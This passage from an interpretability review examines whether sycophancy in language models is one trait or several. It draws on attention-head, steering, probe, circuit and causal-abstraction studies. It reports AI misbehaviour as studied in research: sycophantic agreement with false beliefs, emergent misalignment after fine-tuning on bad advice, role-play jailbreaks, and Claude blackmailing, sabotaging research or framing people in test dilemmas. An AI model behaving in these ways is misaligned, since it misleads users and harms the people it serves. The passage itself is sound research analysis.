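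A single agreement feature could produce the whole pattern, although a similarity near zero suggests that the model has two separate ways of agreeing. For example, a model might have one feature for agreeing with the user and another for whether the user's claim is true, each either +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. Genuine agreement is then at (1, 1) and sycophantic agreement at (1, −1). Subtracting from each the average of the other three combinations gives vectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles and so have zero similarity. In early layers, before the model has computed whether the claim is true, only the agreement feature varies, so both vectors point the same way.

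Steering is a better test because it shows whether one behaviour can change without the others. The table gives the average change across layers, in percentage points.

| Model | Vector | Change in the intended behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
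| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

These numbers are good evidence that praise is separate from agreement, but much weaker evidence that the two kinds of agreement are separate from each other. Without steering, Qwen agreed with all the true claims and almost none of the false ones. The researchers then steered it towards sycophantic agreement and away from genuine agreement. A general push towards agreeing couldn't have raised genuine agreement any further, and a general push away from agreeing could hardly have lowered sycophantic agreement. So the experiment had little chance of detecting a shared mechanism.

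A harder set of questions about common misconceptions partly avoids this problem because the model initially agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its replies. On these questions, the two behaviours look partly separate, since the sycophantic agreement vector changed its intended behaviour 4.5 times as much as any other behaviour, and the genuine agreement vector changed its own 2.9 times as much.

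The praise vector may represent the presence of a compliment more than a tendency to flatter, because Vennemeyer and colleagues themselves added the compliments to the replies. They note that they had no realistic benchmark for praise.

A single persona vector for sycophancy can work even if praise and agreement are separate, because a vector built from mixed examples overlaps with both. If agreement lies along (1, 0) and praise along (0, 1), the mixture points somewhere near (1, 1), and adding it increases both. Successful steering with a "sycophancy vector" is therefore not evidence that sycophancy is a single trait.

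### Sycophancy and lying

A model that agrees with a user's false belief may have missed the error, or it may have detected it and agreed anyway. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues for the second explanation because many of the same attention heads respond to a falsehood whether a user asserts it or it appears in an isolated statement.

Pandey compared two contrasts in twelve open models. In the sycophancy contrast, a user gives either a wrong or a right answer to a trivia question and asks, "Am I correct?" In the lying contrast, the prompt asks whether a statement is true or false, and the statement is sometimes one and sometimes the other. A head's score is the size of the difference between what it adds to the residual stream, on average, in the two halves of a contrast. Pandey then took the K highest-scoring heads for each contrast, with K close to the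 square root of the number of heads N. Two random lists of that length would share about

K × K / N ≈ 1

head. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, the two lists of 32 shared 21. Across the twelve models, the shared portion ranged from 40% to 87%.

Setting the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging statements went from 69% to 70%. These heads therefore seem to reduce sycophancy in Gemma, unlike the opinion heads, whose removal made Llama less sycophantic. The effect did not hold in Qwen3-8B, which initially agreed with every wrong claim and became 61 percentage points less sycophantic when its shared heads were zeroed. Its accuracy at judging statements was 50% before and after, the same as guessing, so the unchanged accuracy is not evidence that any knowledge survived.

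Chen and colleagues object that the heads probably reflect truthfulness, not opinion. Both halves of the sycophancy contrast contain a user's opinion, and they differ in whether that opinion is correct. A head that responds to falsehood will therefore score highly both on this contrast and when the task is to judge statements. The contrast also doesn't measure whether the model gave in, since a prompt with a mistaken user belongs to the "sycophancy" half even if the model corrects the mistake.

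The objection seems right, and some of Pandey's controls support it. In Gemma-2-2B, the overlap stayed at 13 of 15 heads when Pandey replaced the lying task with another that involved judging correctness, and dropped to 5 of 15 when the replacement involved no such judgement. When the user's opinion had no right answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, many of the same heads scored highly but wrote in a nearly perpendicular direction. Pandey also uses "lying" to mean a signal that separates true assertions from false ones.

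A separate contrast uses prompts that tell the model to be dishonest, which is closer to lying in the ordinary sense. Its overlap with sycophancy ranged from 25% to 74% in seven models. But the prompts being compared differ in their instructions as well as in the truth of what the model is about to assert. When heads were ranked by patching them one at a time, sycophancy and lying shared only 3 of the top 15 in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 10 and 11 in two smaller models.

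The results still support the narrower claim that models often detect the user's error. This fits the earlier evidence that a user's opinion changes which answer the model retrieves without erasing the knowledge stored in the model.

Detecting that the user is wrong is different from detecting that the model is giving in. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied giving in, using cases in which Llama-3.3-70B abandoned its original answer to match a user who claimed expertise. Probes trained on five kinds of truth, including empirical facts and logic, transferred well between those kinds but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on the sycophantic answers. By contrast, Pandey's probes transferred from sycophancy prompts to false statements with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models. The results probably differ largely because the two groups labelled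 different things.

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the kinds of truth and lying together, and it did well on every kind, so the activations do contain a common direction for falsehood. But steering along such a direction slightly worsened the model's preference for correct answers, while steering along directions specific to one kind of truth improved it. A representation can therefore be common to several behaviours without causing them.

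Their results are also a reason for caution about the similarities reported for sycophancy and praise. Ordinary cosine similarity gives every direction equal weight, although activations hardly vary along most of them. Ying and colleagues weighted each direction by how much the activations vary along it. The weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary similarity. For example, the vectors (1, 2) and (1, −2) have an ordinary similarity of −0.6. If the variance along the second entry is a hundredth of that along the first, their weighted similarity is 0.92, and as probes they would give almost the same results.

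### One cause behind many misbehaviours

The clearest case of a common cause involves seemingly unrelated behaviours. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 bad answers in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. The models then behaved badly outside that field too. One trained only on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. Training on good advice had no such effect.

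To find the cause, the researchers ran a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations before and after fine-tuning, using 44 prompts unrelated to the training data. From 2.1 million units, they picked 1,000 whose activity had risen, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that affected misbehaviour most. The strongest, which they named the toxic persona feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

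The researchers suggest that a model learns about many characters in pretraining, including villains. Fine-tuning rewards bad car advice, and strengthening the representation of a villain makes that advice more likely, along with the villain's other habits. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found support for this in four open models. Steering single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and the web documents most closely tied to these features included many stories about villains and domination.

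"Misaligned" is another broad word, covering behaviours with several partly shared causes. The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not state more falsehoods, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire could increase falsehoods. Models trained on obviously bad advice gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly bad advice, and had more activity in a feature for sarcasm in fiction. No single feature's effect matched any fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour.

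Wang and colleagues also found that the cause can appear before the behaviour. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, but the models still scored zero for misalignment. They began to misbehave when the bad share was between 25% and 75%.

Anthropic researchers reported a different kind of common cause in April 2026. They found that representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 affect several behaviours, including sycophancy and blackmail. These representations might help explain why a trait varies within a conversation, since a text can introduce fear or desperation at any point. The finding doesn't depend on the model feeling anything.

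### Explaining traits by character

Persona features suggest a more general explanation, in which a model's traits come from the character it portrays. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) build on several earlier writers to develop this idea into a theory of AI assistants. In their account, a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves. Marks, Lindsey and Olah are unsure how complete this account is.

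To predict the effect of a training example, the theory asks what sort of character would give that reply to that prompt. One way to write this is as an update of probabilities:

P(character | reply) ∝ P(reply | character) × P(character)

Here is how it might work for a model trained to write code with security flaws, with invented numbers.

| Character | Probability before | Chance of writing the flaw | Probability after |
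|---|---|---|---|
| Careful engineer | 90% | 1% | 26% |
| Careless engineer | 8% | 20% | 46% |
| Malicious engineer | 2% | 50% | 29% |

The probability of the malicious character rises from 2% to 29%, and everything else malicious characters do becomes more likely too. If the user had explicitly asked for flawed code, almost any character would have supplied it, so the three probabilities would hardly change. Researchers have prevented emergent misalignment by adding such a request to the training prompts without changing the code, a method called inoculation prompting.

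The theory implies that traits will occur together in a model if they go together in the characters it learned from. In one experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might. For sycophancy, this suggests that training a model to abandon correct answers will also make it flatter people, because characters who do one often do the other. The steering results are compatible with this prediction. They show that a researcher can steer praise or agreement separately, but training could still strengthen both.

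A weakness of the theory is that the same data can fit many characters. Bad medical advice might come from someone malicious, careless or joking, and each would behave differently in other situations. The theory needs an independent measure of which character the model has moved towards, and persona features are one candidate.

### The Assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried to map a model's characters. They asked three open models to play 275 roles, averaged the activations for each role, and looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. In every model, the main direction had characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and characters such as consultants and reviewers at the other. The models' default replies lay very close to the consultant end. They defined the Assistant axis as the average activation for those default replies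 minus the average over all the roles.

When the researchers used 240 traits instead of roles, the main direction ran from traits such as calm, methodical and conscientious at one end to flippant, mercurial and bitter at the other. A model that moves along this direction should therefore change in many traits at once. But these results, like persona vectors, come from models following instructions, so they may partly reflect which words the models associate with one another.

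Models move along the axis in ordinary use. In simulated conversations, they stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved away when the user was emotionally vulnerable or pressed them about their own nature. The researchers also had models play a role in one turn and then asked them a harmful question. Position along the axis after the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers (r = 0.39 to 0.52), accounting for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Distance from the Assistant doesn't identify which character the model is playing, however. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

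Lu and colleagues also tested whether keeping a model near the Assistant prevents harm. Their method, activation capping, intervenes only when the model has moved too far:

h′ = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. With τ = 5, an activation at position 2 gives a minimum of −3, so the method adds 3v to move it up to 5. An activation at position 7 does not change. Capping activations this way at several layers cut harmful answers to role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability.

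Sycophancy doesn't fit neatly on the axis, because it may be part of the default Assistant character in some conversations and a departure from it in others. When the researchers steered base models towards the Assistant, the models more often described themselves as friendly, kind or helpful, and such a character could plausibly be eager to please. Yet models that had moved away from the Assistant sometimes reinforced users' delusions.

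### How a character changes an answer

A position on an axis doesn't show how a persona leads to a particular reply. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (August 2025) traces one example in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers told the model it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. It replied that it didn't know, although it answered correctly as a graduate student or with no role.

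The attribution graph led from features for preschool students to features for young children, then to features for speaking as a child, and from there to features for "I don't know". A separate feature, for problems that cannot easily be solved, also strengthened this last step. It was active when the model played a graduate student, but the model still answered. The feature was inactive when the model, playing a preschooler, was asked for the square root of 25, and the model gave the answer. Strengthening the feature made the model more likely to refuse this question too.

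The circuit shows how the character combines with the question, which a persona vector leaves out. Neither playing a child nor facing a hard problem is enough on its own to produce ignorance. This analysis is preliminary and covers a single prompt, but the same approach could show whether a sycophantic persona makes a model give in by the route that the opinion heads use or by a different one.

### Training as a test of a common cause

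Researchers can also use training to check for a common cause. If one cause produces a trait in every setting, training that changes that cause in one setting should change the trait in the others.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes attempts to train harmful behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4 by fine-tuning it on different kinds of data. In fictional dilemmas, the model had sometimes blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime, at an average rate of 22% across three tests.

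| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of these explained dilemmas | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two methods did equally well on these tests. But in automated audits that covered other situations, training on cases like the tests didn't reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice did best. Its training data contained only conversations in which a user faced a difficult choice, and the AI never had to act on its own.

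When training a model to give advice changes how it acts, that is good evidence that the two share some cause. It is unclear how unified that cause is. The researchers based the advice on many sections of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should behave, so the data could have changed several separate tendencies at once. The quality of the replies also mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the replies to fit the constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

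Other results in the study fit an explanation based on character. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if some of its good behaviour were tied to the character it had been trained to play. Training a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

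The failure of the narrower training is harder to interpret. The misbehaviour in the audits might have had different causes, but a model can also learn to recognise a set of similar dilemmas and do well on them without changing any broader disposition. Successful transfer is therefore stronger evidence for a common cause than failed transfer is against one.

In a comparable test by Pandey, training two small models to correct mistaken users reduced sycophancy from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. A probe trained to detect mistaken users still transferred to false statements about as well as before. The training seems to have changed how the models responded to errors they already detected. A useful next step would be to train a model only against sycophantic agreement and measure how much it flatters people. The persona selection model suggests that flattery would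 also fall, but it would not change if the two behaviours had fully separate mechanisms.

### One disposition or several

If flattery didn't fall, "sycophancy" might be a mistaken category, as "jade" turned out to be when chemists found that it covered two different minerals. Or sycophancy might be a single disposition with several mechanisms, just as someone can be reliably punctual because of a good memory on some days and an alarm on others.

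A disposition is defined by what a system tends to do, so separate mechanisms don't by themselves show that there are separate traits. It matters more whether the behaviours occur together, and whether the same changes in circumstances or training affect them all. Giving in to a user's stated opinion and giving in to a bare "Are you sure?" seem to be one trait. They involve largely different attention heads, but in both cases the model drops a correct answer because the user seems unhappy with it.

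Praise and agreement are a better example of the first reading. They are different acts with different internal directions. Benchmarks can also rank the same model family as both the most and the least sycophantic, so there is little reason to expect different forms of sycophancy to rise and fall together. Researchers who measure one shouldn't report it as a measure of the other.

Traits with separate mechanisms inside a model may still share a cause outside it. If the people who rate a model's answers like both agreement and compliments, training on their ratings will strengthen both, even if the two behaviours share no components. Changing what the ratings reward could then reduce both, while ablating the attention heads behind agreement would not affect the compliments.

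## Testing whether a mechanism explains a trait

Ablating a few attention heads can show that sycophantic agreement depends on them, but not what they do. To explain what they do, a researcher might propose a small algorithm in which the heads pass on the user's opinion and the model then looks up the wrong option. A network with billions of parameters doesn't contain such an algorithm in any obvious sense, so researchers need a rule for deciding when the algorithm correctly describes the network. The best-developed rule comes from the theory of causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory as a common language for mechanistic interpretability, meant to help researchers avoid just-so stories about a model's internals.

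### Swapping values in an algorithm and a network

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat both the algorithm and the network as causal models. Each is a set of variables with rules for computing some of them from others. A researcher pairs every variable of the algorithm with a part of the network, and specifies how to translate the activations there into the variable's values. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every permitted intervention i,

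τ(network's state after i) = algorithm's state after ω(i)

Here τ translates states and ω translates interventions. Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same state as making the matching change in the algorithm.

The usual intervention sets a variable to the value it would have had on another input, which is called patching when done in a network. The agreement score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of these interventions after which the algorithm and the network give the same output.

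In a hypothetical test, a researcher proposes an algorithm for sycophantic agreement with two variables. U is the option the user favours, or "none" if the user gives no opinion, and K is the correct option, as stored in the model. The algorithm outputs K if U is "none" and U otherwise. The researcher matches U to the output of the opinion heads and K to the output of the answer-retrieval heads, then makes 200 swaps of these outputs between prompts. Without swaps, the model agrees with the user on every prompt that contains an opinion.

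| Value copied in | Prompt that receives it | Algorithm's answer | Network agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| U = A | User favours B, correct answer D | A | 42 of 50 |
| U = none | User favours B, correct answer D | D | 38 of 50 |
| K = C | No opinion, correct answer D | C | 45 of 50 |
| K = C | User favours B, correct answer D | B | 8 of 50 |

The score is 133/200, or 66.5%, and most of the disagreement is in the last row. If the user's opinion overrides the known answer, changing K should make no difference when the user favours B. But suppose the network switched to C in 40 of those 50 cases.

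A rival algorithm, in which U determines which option the model looks up and the model answers with that option, fits better. Under this algorithm, replacing the looked-up value with C should change the answer to C whether or not the user has an opinion. The rival makes the same predictions as the first algorithm in the other three rows, so its score is (42 + 38 + 45 + 40)/200, or 82.5%. The two algorithms give identical answers on every ordinary prompt, so only the swaps distinguish them. The rival resembles Chen and colleagues' account of Llama, in which the opinion redirects the model's lookup.

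The total score can mislead. Under the first algorithm, a part of the network that had no influence on the answer would have passed the last row perfectly, because the predicted answer there does not change. Reporting each kind of swap separately is therefore safer.

A variable may not correspond to whole heads or neurons. Researchers can then look for a direction v, of length 1, that carries the variable, and swap only the part of the activations that lies along it:

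h′ = h + ((s − h) · v)v

Here h is the activation vector from the prompt that receives the value, and s is the one from the prompt that supplies it. If v = (0.6, 0.8), h = (5, 0) and s = (0, 10), then the component along v is 3 for h and 8 for s. The swap replaces the 3 with 8 by adding 5v to h, which gives (8, 4). Both entries of h change, although the swap changes only one variable.

Distributed alignment search automates this by training a rotation of the activation space until the swaps give the outputs the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues describe its use on a network that had learned to detect when two pairs of objects either both matched or both differed. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers could not match the results for each pair to groups of neurons, but they could match them to parts of the rotated activation space.

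*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that an algorithm and a network can agree on outputs under all matching interventions even when it is unclear where the network represents each variable. A stricter notion, constructive abstraction, requires a separate block of the network for each variable.

### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Training the mapping creates a problem, because a flexible enough mapping can compute the algorithm itself. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the mapping can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of almost any network that solves the task. Their most important assumption is that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so each layer preserves all the information in the input. Roughly, the mapping can then act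 as a lookup table. It identifies the inputs from the activations, computes the answer the algorithm would give after the swap, and inserts activations that lead to that answer.

Experiments show that an algorithm can appear to match a language model that has not learned the task. They used indirect object identification, a standard test case in circuit research, in which a model has to complete sentences like "Ann and Bob were in the garden, and Bob gave a rose to". With a flexible non-linear mapping, an algorithm for this task perfectly matched models whose weights were still random. It also matched two small trained models that had never learned the task, though less well. The same method could probably find "the user's opinion overrides the known answer" in a model that had never processed a conversation.

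One solution is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. In the largest model for which Sutter and colleagues trained mappings, agreement under a linear mapping rose during training roughly as the model's accuracy did, as a sensible measure should. But some networks store information nonlinearly, so the restriction needs its own justification. Linear mappings can also produce spurious findings. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some can join causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural. More flexible linear mappings made spurious findings more likely, but plain rotations failed on tasks that needed the extra flexibility.

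Testing the mapping on new cases is a better solution. The non-linear mapping of Sutter and colleagues agreed poorly with the algorithm when the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences. Geiger and colleagues base their reply on this point. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that anyone can map onto it, because the mapping gives control over the network's outputs. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what a system will do in new circumstances, and a contrived mapping is unlikely to do that.

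For sycophancy, this would mean fitting a mapping on four-option questions, then applying it unchanged to free-form trivia or to conversations in which the user only hints at a view. Chen and colleagues found that mostly the same heads carry the opinion in several formats, which is evidence of roughly this kind. It is weaker than a test with a fixed mapping because they ranked the heads separately in each format.

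New cases also help with imperfect scores. An agreement of 82.5% leaves 35 swaps unexplained, and a researcher could add exceptions to the algorithm until it fitted them all. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler, slightly inaccurate algorithm may still explain more. It is more likely to carry over to new inputs, and it lets researchers describe some of the mismatches as errors. For example, the network might represent the user as favouring B when the user favours A. If the algorithm had an exception for every such case, researchers could not describe any of them as errors.

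### Several circuits for one behaviour

Several accounts can fit one behaviour even without elaborate mappings. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that every possible circuit could be checked. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It contained 85 circuits that each computed the function perfectly on their own.

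The neurons in each of these circuits could also be interpreted as steps in more than 500 different logical formulas on average. For example, "at least one input is true, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first" are different procedures with the same result. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network was no more conclusive. The researchers tried two algorithms, and both fitted the network perfectly, in a total of 159 possible placements.

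As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when a network had to learn several functions at once, so the problem may be less severe in language models, which use the same components for many tasks. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

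Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in the language model GPT-2. They looked for a circuit for indirect object identification, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each performed the task perfectly with all other connections set to zero. They had 96 connections in common, so the overlap was

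96 / (1,158 + 1,289 − 96) = 4.1%

This is about as much as chance would produce. The researchers conclude that a language model has no single mechanism for a task, and that a circuit is one of many valid versions.

They also found that removing the first circuit from the model reduced accuracy to 46%, no better than guessing between the two names, even though about 93% of the second circuit was still in place. The drop isn't surprising, because the search favoured circuits whose removal does damage. But it shows that the second circuit, which can do the task alone, couldn't do it among the remaining connections. So if two circuits each work in isolation, the intact model doesn't necessarily use both.

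To test the opinion heads, Chen and colleagues patched activations from matching prompts into the whole model, so the other components kept running much as they normally do. This is a better test of what the heads contribute in ordinary operation. It still doesn't rule out that another set of heads could have the same effect, just as several steering vectors can change a trait equally well.

Méloux and colleagues discuss two views on whether an explanation needs to be unique. A pragmatist can accept any explanation that gives good predictions and control, just as physicists accept both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe motion in different terms but predict the same results. Someone who wants a unique explanation has to add criteria, for example that the explanation must justify leaving out the rest of the network. Choosing the smallest circuit isn't enough, because a circuit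 with one more neuron may describe a completely different procedure.

The pragmatic answer is enough for sycophancy as long as the rival circuits lead to the same decisions. Suppose that ablating either of two circuits stops a model from adopting wrong answers, but ablating the first also stops it from accepting correct ones. A developer then has a practical reason to care which circuit the model uses. Researchers can also use this difference to distinguish the two circuits experimentally.

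### Circuits that recur and circuits that are specific

A circuit that explains how a model performs a task should recur across examples of the task and differ from the circuits for unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani (2026) call these properties consistency and specificity in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They tested both in five models on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of units with the largest estimated effect on the answer. A task's circuit consisted of the units selected for at least half of its prompts.

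They measured consistency by how much of a single prompt's circuit also belonged to the task's circuit. Their measure of specificity was

gap = accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by ablating another task's circuit

Suppose that ablating a model's addition circuit lowers its addition score by 60 points, and that ablating its circuits for other tasks lowers that score by 58 points on average. The addition circuit clearly matters for addition, but with a gap of only 2 points, the result is little evidence of how the model adds.

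The researchers used two fast methods of estimating each unit's effect, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) and relevance patching (RelP).

| Units | Method | Median consistency | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and blocks of neurons | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Attention heads and blocks of neurons | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
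| Single neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole components recur reliably across a task's prompts but are much the same for every task. Neuron circuits differ between tasks, but few of their neurons recur from one prompt to the next. In a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, units of a sparse autoencoder behaved much like neurons, with only slightly better consistency.

Component circuits have poor specificity partly because of the choice of unit. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits under EAP-IG, and 14 of them were entire blocks of neurons. Setting a whole block to zero could impair performance on almost any task. A circuit made only of attention heads might be more specific.

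The choice of method also affects which components are found. The two methods' whole-component circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, calculated as in the GPT-2 example, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. A published list of components may therefore reflect the search method more than the task.

Chen and colleagues partly test how specific the opinion heads are, using label-swapped prompts and ablations on plain questions. A broader test would include unrelated tasks, such as finding a name mentioned earlier in a text, because heads that refer back to part of the prompt could well be useful there too.

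### Circuits for single prompts

Because circuits vary between prompts, some researchers trace one prompt at a time. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, write nine paraphrases of a question, trace a circuit from each version, and keep the circuit that best reproduces the model's preference on the original question. They score a circuit by

1 − |m_model − m_circuit| / |m_model − m_corrupted|

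and count negative values as 0. Here m is the margin by which the correct option is preferred, and the corrupted version is the full model's margin after the researchers remove key information from the question. If the margins are 0.8 for the model, 0.6 for the circuit and 0.3 for the corrupted question, the score is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6.

On MMLU questions, circuits with 1.3% of the connections in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had an average score of 0.6. Tracing only the original question required about half of all connections to do as well. Choosing the best of ten circuits makes the result look better than a typical circuit would, but the circuits weren't random. In one example of indirect object identification, each circuit had about 500 connections, and 66 connections appeared in every circuit, including the one for the whole task.

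Circuits for different prompts seem to fall into groups. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced the signals that cause each attention head to attend where it does. In GPT-2, the circuits for indirect object identification clustered by the order of the names. In a small Pythia model, they clustered by finer details of wording. Heads received different signals in different clusters. When models did the task in four languages, they used largely the same components, but the signals were often specific to one language.

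The same heads may be active on every prompt while the information they pass along changes, which helps explain why component circuits can look so stable. The number of people in the sentence can also matter. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that prompts about three people formed a separate cluster from prompts about two.

Results also vary between models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared four tasks in three small models, each using about a billion parameters per token. No two of the 12 task-model combinations had both the same main type of component and the same size of effect.

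If a task this simple has several circuits, a broad trait probably has many. Prompts that state an opinion and prompts that only ask "Are you sure?" involve largely different attention heads. Before claiming to explain a trait, researchers need to sample the prompts that bring it out and check how many of them the circuit covers. An average over all the prompts could describe a mechanism that the model doesn't use for any of them.

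### How much detail an explanation needs

A circuit could pass all these tests and still not be the best explanation of a trait. Philosophers disagree about how much detail a good explanation should include.

On the mechanist view, explaining a behaviour means showing which parts produce it, what each part does and how they work together. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability researchers are looking for explanations of this kind. The paper adds that mechanisms are nested. For example, a neuron's firing is one step in a larger brain process, and is itself produced by ion channels opening and closing. So a mechanist doesn't have to prefer the lowest level.

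*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) illustrates the benefits of mechanistic interpretability with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability tests could not have predicted this mistake. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images and to written words, which explains the mistake and makes similar ones predictable.

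The mechanist view works well for the helium question. Saying that the model gives in to users describes the switch, while the circuit shows how the model retrieves hydrogen and where a developer could intervene. The view works less well for sycophancy as a whole. A mechanist could give one mechanism for agreeing with stated opinions, another for backing down when asked "Are you sure?" and a third for flattery. But this list would leave out what may unite these behaviours, which is that people who rated the model's answers liked all three.

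A second view is that the best cause contains no more detail than the effect requires. The philosopher Stephen Yablo illustrated this in 1992 with a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things. The pigeon pecks at a scarlet triangle. Anything scarlet is red, but Yablo argues that the triangle's redness is the better candidate for the cause, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle. James Woodward, whose account of causation influenced Geiger and colleagues, describes causes as things one could change to change an effect. He also values this proportionality between cause and effect, but treats it as a matter of degree.

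The exact activations in the helium run, like the scarlet, are too specific to explain why the model chose B. It would also have chosen B with somewhat different activations, for instance if the user had described hydrogen without naming it. "The model registers that the user favours B" is closer to the right level of detail, like the red. Likewise, a list of Llama's opinion heads is too specific to explain why chat models in general give in, because Mistral and Gemma use other heads in a similar arrangement.

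But proportionality can also require more detail, so the pigeon example is not a general argument for high-level explanations. When the user stated a wrong opinion, Llama changed its answer on only about a third of the questions it could otherwise answer, so the user favouring B usually isn't enough to make it switch. A proportional cause would include whatever distinguishes that third from the rest, and researchers may have to examine the activations to find it.

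Someone who takes Daniel Dennett's intentional stance ignores a system's parts and predicts its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A chess player, for example, can expect a program to protect its queen without knowing anything about its code. Dennett holds that if such predictions are reliable enough, the system really has those beliefs and desires, whatever produces its behaviour.

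From the intentional stance, a sycophantic model wants to please the user and believes that the user favours B. This single explanation covers both agreement and flattery, which no known circuit does, but it makes some wrong predictions. A model that wanted to please should agree more often when a user asks for agreement, but Parikh found that ending a question with "right?" usually made models agree less. A defender could reply that the models believe users dislike flatterers. However, if each surprising result has to be explained by adding another belief, the stance loses the simplicity that made it attractive.

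The explanation that the model wants to please can also be compared directly with the circuit. Suppose B is wrong and a user says, "I think it's B, but I'm only guessing, so please correct me." A model that wants to please should give the correct answer. If the opinion heads only pass on a reference to B, the model may well answer B anyway.

Pluralists think the right level of explanation depends on the question. Williams and colleagues take this position, and think researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. For example, explaining why the model said hydrogen instead of helium requires knowing how the opinion influenced the answer, but comparing prompts could reveal a great deal about why the model gave in to one phrasing and not another.

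Pluralism can be used to excuse any account that somebody finds useful, but Méloux and colleagues suggest a limit. Accounts can coexist if they answer different questions or simplify the network in different ways. They conflict if they share an aim and a way of simplifying yet describe different computations. Causal abstraction extends this limit to accounts at different levels, because a high-level account has to agree with a low-level one about the effects of matching interventions. In the invented experiment with 200 swaps, a pluralist could keep both the behavioural rule that the model adopts stated opinions and the algorithm in which the opinion redirects the lookup. The pluralist would have to reject the algorithm in which the opinion overrides a known answer, because it was wrong about 42 of the last 50 swaps.

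## Combining behavioural and internal evidence in investigations of models

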